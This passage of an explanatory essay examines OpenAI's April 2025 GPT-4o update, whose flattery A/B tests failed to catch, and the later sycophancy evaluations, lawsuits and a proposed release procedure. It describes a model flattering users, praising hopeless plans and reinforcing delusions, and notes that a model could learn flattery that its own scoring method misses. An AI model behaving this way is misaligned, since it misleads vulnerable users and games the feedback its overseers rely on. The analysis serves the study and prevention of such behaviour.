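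OpenAI's account differs slightly. OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, where some experts were more worried about tone and style. In both accounts, people noticed a problem but had only their impressions as evidence against good test scores and happy users. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

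### Why the A/B test couldn't catch it

The A/B test measured approval, which the thumbs reward had already trained the model to win. If people approve of flattery, more flattery improves both the training reward and the test result.

Take the made-up audit from earlier, in which mistaken users gave a thumbs-up to 80% of answers that agreed with them and 60% of corrections. Suppose one conversation in ten involves a mistaken user. The old model corrects 70% of these users and the new one corrects 20%. Their approval is:

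old model: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 80% = 66%
new model: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 80% = 76%

If nothing else changes, overall approval rises by 1 point, while the share of all conversations in which the model backs a mistake rises from 3% to 8%. A bigger test would only make the company more certain about the 1-point gain. Counting how many people come back has the same weakness, because flattery can also bring people back.

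People liked HH in the A/B test but complained as soon as everyone had it. The chatbot even told somebody who proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal that the plan had potential. The test could still have correctly measured what the average user preferred, at least at first. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most *vocal* users hated the update, and these users may not have been typical. People may also enjoy praise at first and find it irritating by the twentieth time.

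That would make the episode more worrying, because OpenAI noticed the flattery only when it became bad enough to annoy people. Some milder flattery did remain. The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI went back to GG anyway, because an older version would have lacked GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

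An A/B test can still reveal flattery if someone counts flattering answers instead of satisfied users. OpenAI did this before releasing its next major model.

### What OpenAI has changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback, but didn't explain how it would measure that.

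OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety report published with GPT-5, reports the sycophancy test the company had promised. On prompts resembling real traffic, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model. In a random sample of the fast model's answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

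These improvements are large, and they also appeared in real traffic, not only on the test prompts. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the same scoring method produced both the reward and the test results, the model could have learned kinds of flattery that the method misses, and the results wouldn't show it. OpenAI also kept using people's preferences to train GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers each question. The router also learns from when users switch models and from measured correctness.

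In October 2025 OpenAI updated the default model again, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that 65% to 80% fewer responses to people in distress fell short of its standards after the update.

By 2026 OpenAI was also replaying real conversations before a release. For GPT-5.5, it took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the final answer and labelled the results automatically. This method can estimate how common a fault will be before any user sees the model, and it doesn't depend on anyone approving of the answers. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used it to estimate that 99.9534% of answers would comply with its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 answers, and ran the same kind of test for deception.

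Replaying would work for sycophancy too, but the new model writes only the last answer. The test therefore can't show what happens when the model flatters someone for 50 turns and the user responds each time.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. That evaluation concerns misaligned behaviour in general, so it may not cover flattery.

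Commercial pressure hasn't gone away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

### What American states have demanded

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about sycophantic and delusional answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter*, 2025). Citing OpenAI's own account, they warned that giving human feedback too much influence, for instance by using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, can make a model more sycophantic than its developers intended.

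The letter made 16 demands and asked for commitments by 16 January 2026. Several concern releases and would require companies to test for sycophancy before offering a model to the public, have a proven procedure for recalling it, and publish safety results before rollout. Companies would also have to name the executives responsible, keep safety decisions separate from revenue, and let outsiders audit the models.

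One of the letter's demands is that companies train everyone who provides human feedback in their policies on sycophancy. That is reasonable for annotators, but a company can hardly train every ChatGPT user before they rate a response.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT's memory lets it reinforce whatever people tell it and draws them in further. According to Benzinga's *Florida takes OpenAI to court, claims ChatGPT endangers users*, the state also argues that affirming users encourages them to pay and gives OpenAI more training material.

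On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their argument that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. Five of the eight had signed the letter, as had Florida. These are allegations, and a court would need evidence about how OpenAI trained and tested its models. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) includes OpenAI's reply that it has already built protections for children and wants policies that apply to the whole industry.

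### A release procedure

Before release, a company should measure the faults it is worried about in a way that played no part in training. For flattery, annotators could count the answers that praise or agree without good reason. In April 2025, this would have given OpenAI's Model Behavior team a measure of flattery to consider alongside the A/B test results. The company should also measure the combined update, since OpenAI's changes had looked fine separately. Training and scoring a version with every combination of the three changes, eight in all, would have been expensive, but it would have shown how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward.

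Some test questions should have known right answers, like the claims that Meta's researchers sorted by validity. Suppose a company writes 200 hopeless business plans and 200 sound ones. If the old version of its model encourages 20 of the hopeless plans and the new one encourages 80, the rate has risen from 10% to 40%, an increase of 30 points with a margin of error of about 8. This test would probably have quickly caught a model that praised the idea of a soggy cereal cafe. The sound plans are needed because otherwise a model could pass by discouraging every plan.

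The company should then break down the results by type of user. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In an A/B test with 100,000 users, those rates would mean about 70 and 150 people, few enough for trained staff to read their conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. A search might have shown that the model was validating doubts and encouraging impulsive acts, but with so few people it could also have missed this.

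Longer trials should measure how users fare, not just whether they return. Before the update, OpenAI and MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied another 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may simply chat more, but it makes daily return a poor measure of success. A better measure would be ratings given in hindsight, some weeks later, by a random sample of users. In April 2025, a trial of a week or two would probably have detected users' irritation with constant praise, but regret over a bad decision might have taken months to appear.

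The company should also name one person who can block a launch and whose pay doesn't depend on user growth. In April 2025 this might have made the biggest difference, because the testers had already sensed the problem. Expert hunches are often wrong, though, and a company that abandoned a model whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. A sensible rule is that an objection delays the launch until someone has measured the thing the tester objects to. For HH, that would have meant spending a few days counting flattering answers.

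If the model passes, the company can release it in stages. OpenAI went from a small test to all its users in two days. With 500 million weekly users, a first stage of 1% would have reached 5 million people, which is surely enough for complaints about absurd praise to surface. The other 495 million would never have used the model. At each stage, staff have to read complaints and check a sample of answers, because looking only at approval would repeat the same A/B test on more people.

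Finally, the company needs a tested way to undo a release. OpenAI acted quickly, changing the system prompt on the Sunday night and restoring the old model within about a day of starting the rollback. But it concedes that changing the system prompt has less effect than retraining, and the model it restored, GG, was itself too sycophantic. If OpenAI had tested GG for flattery beforehand, it would have found this and could have prepared a better fallback. Waiting makes a rollback harder, because people get attached to a flattering model. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that the new model was colder and felt they had lost a friend.
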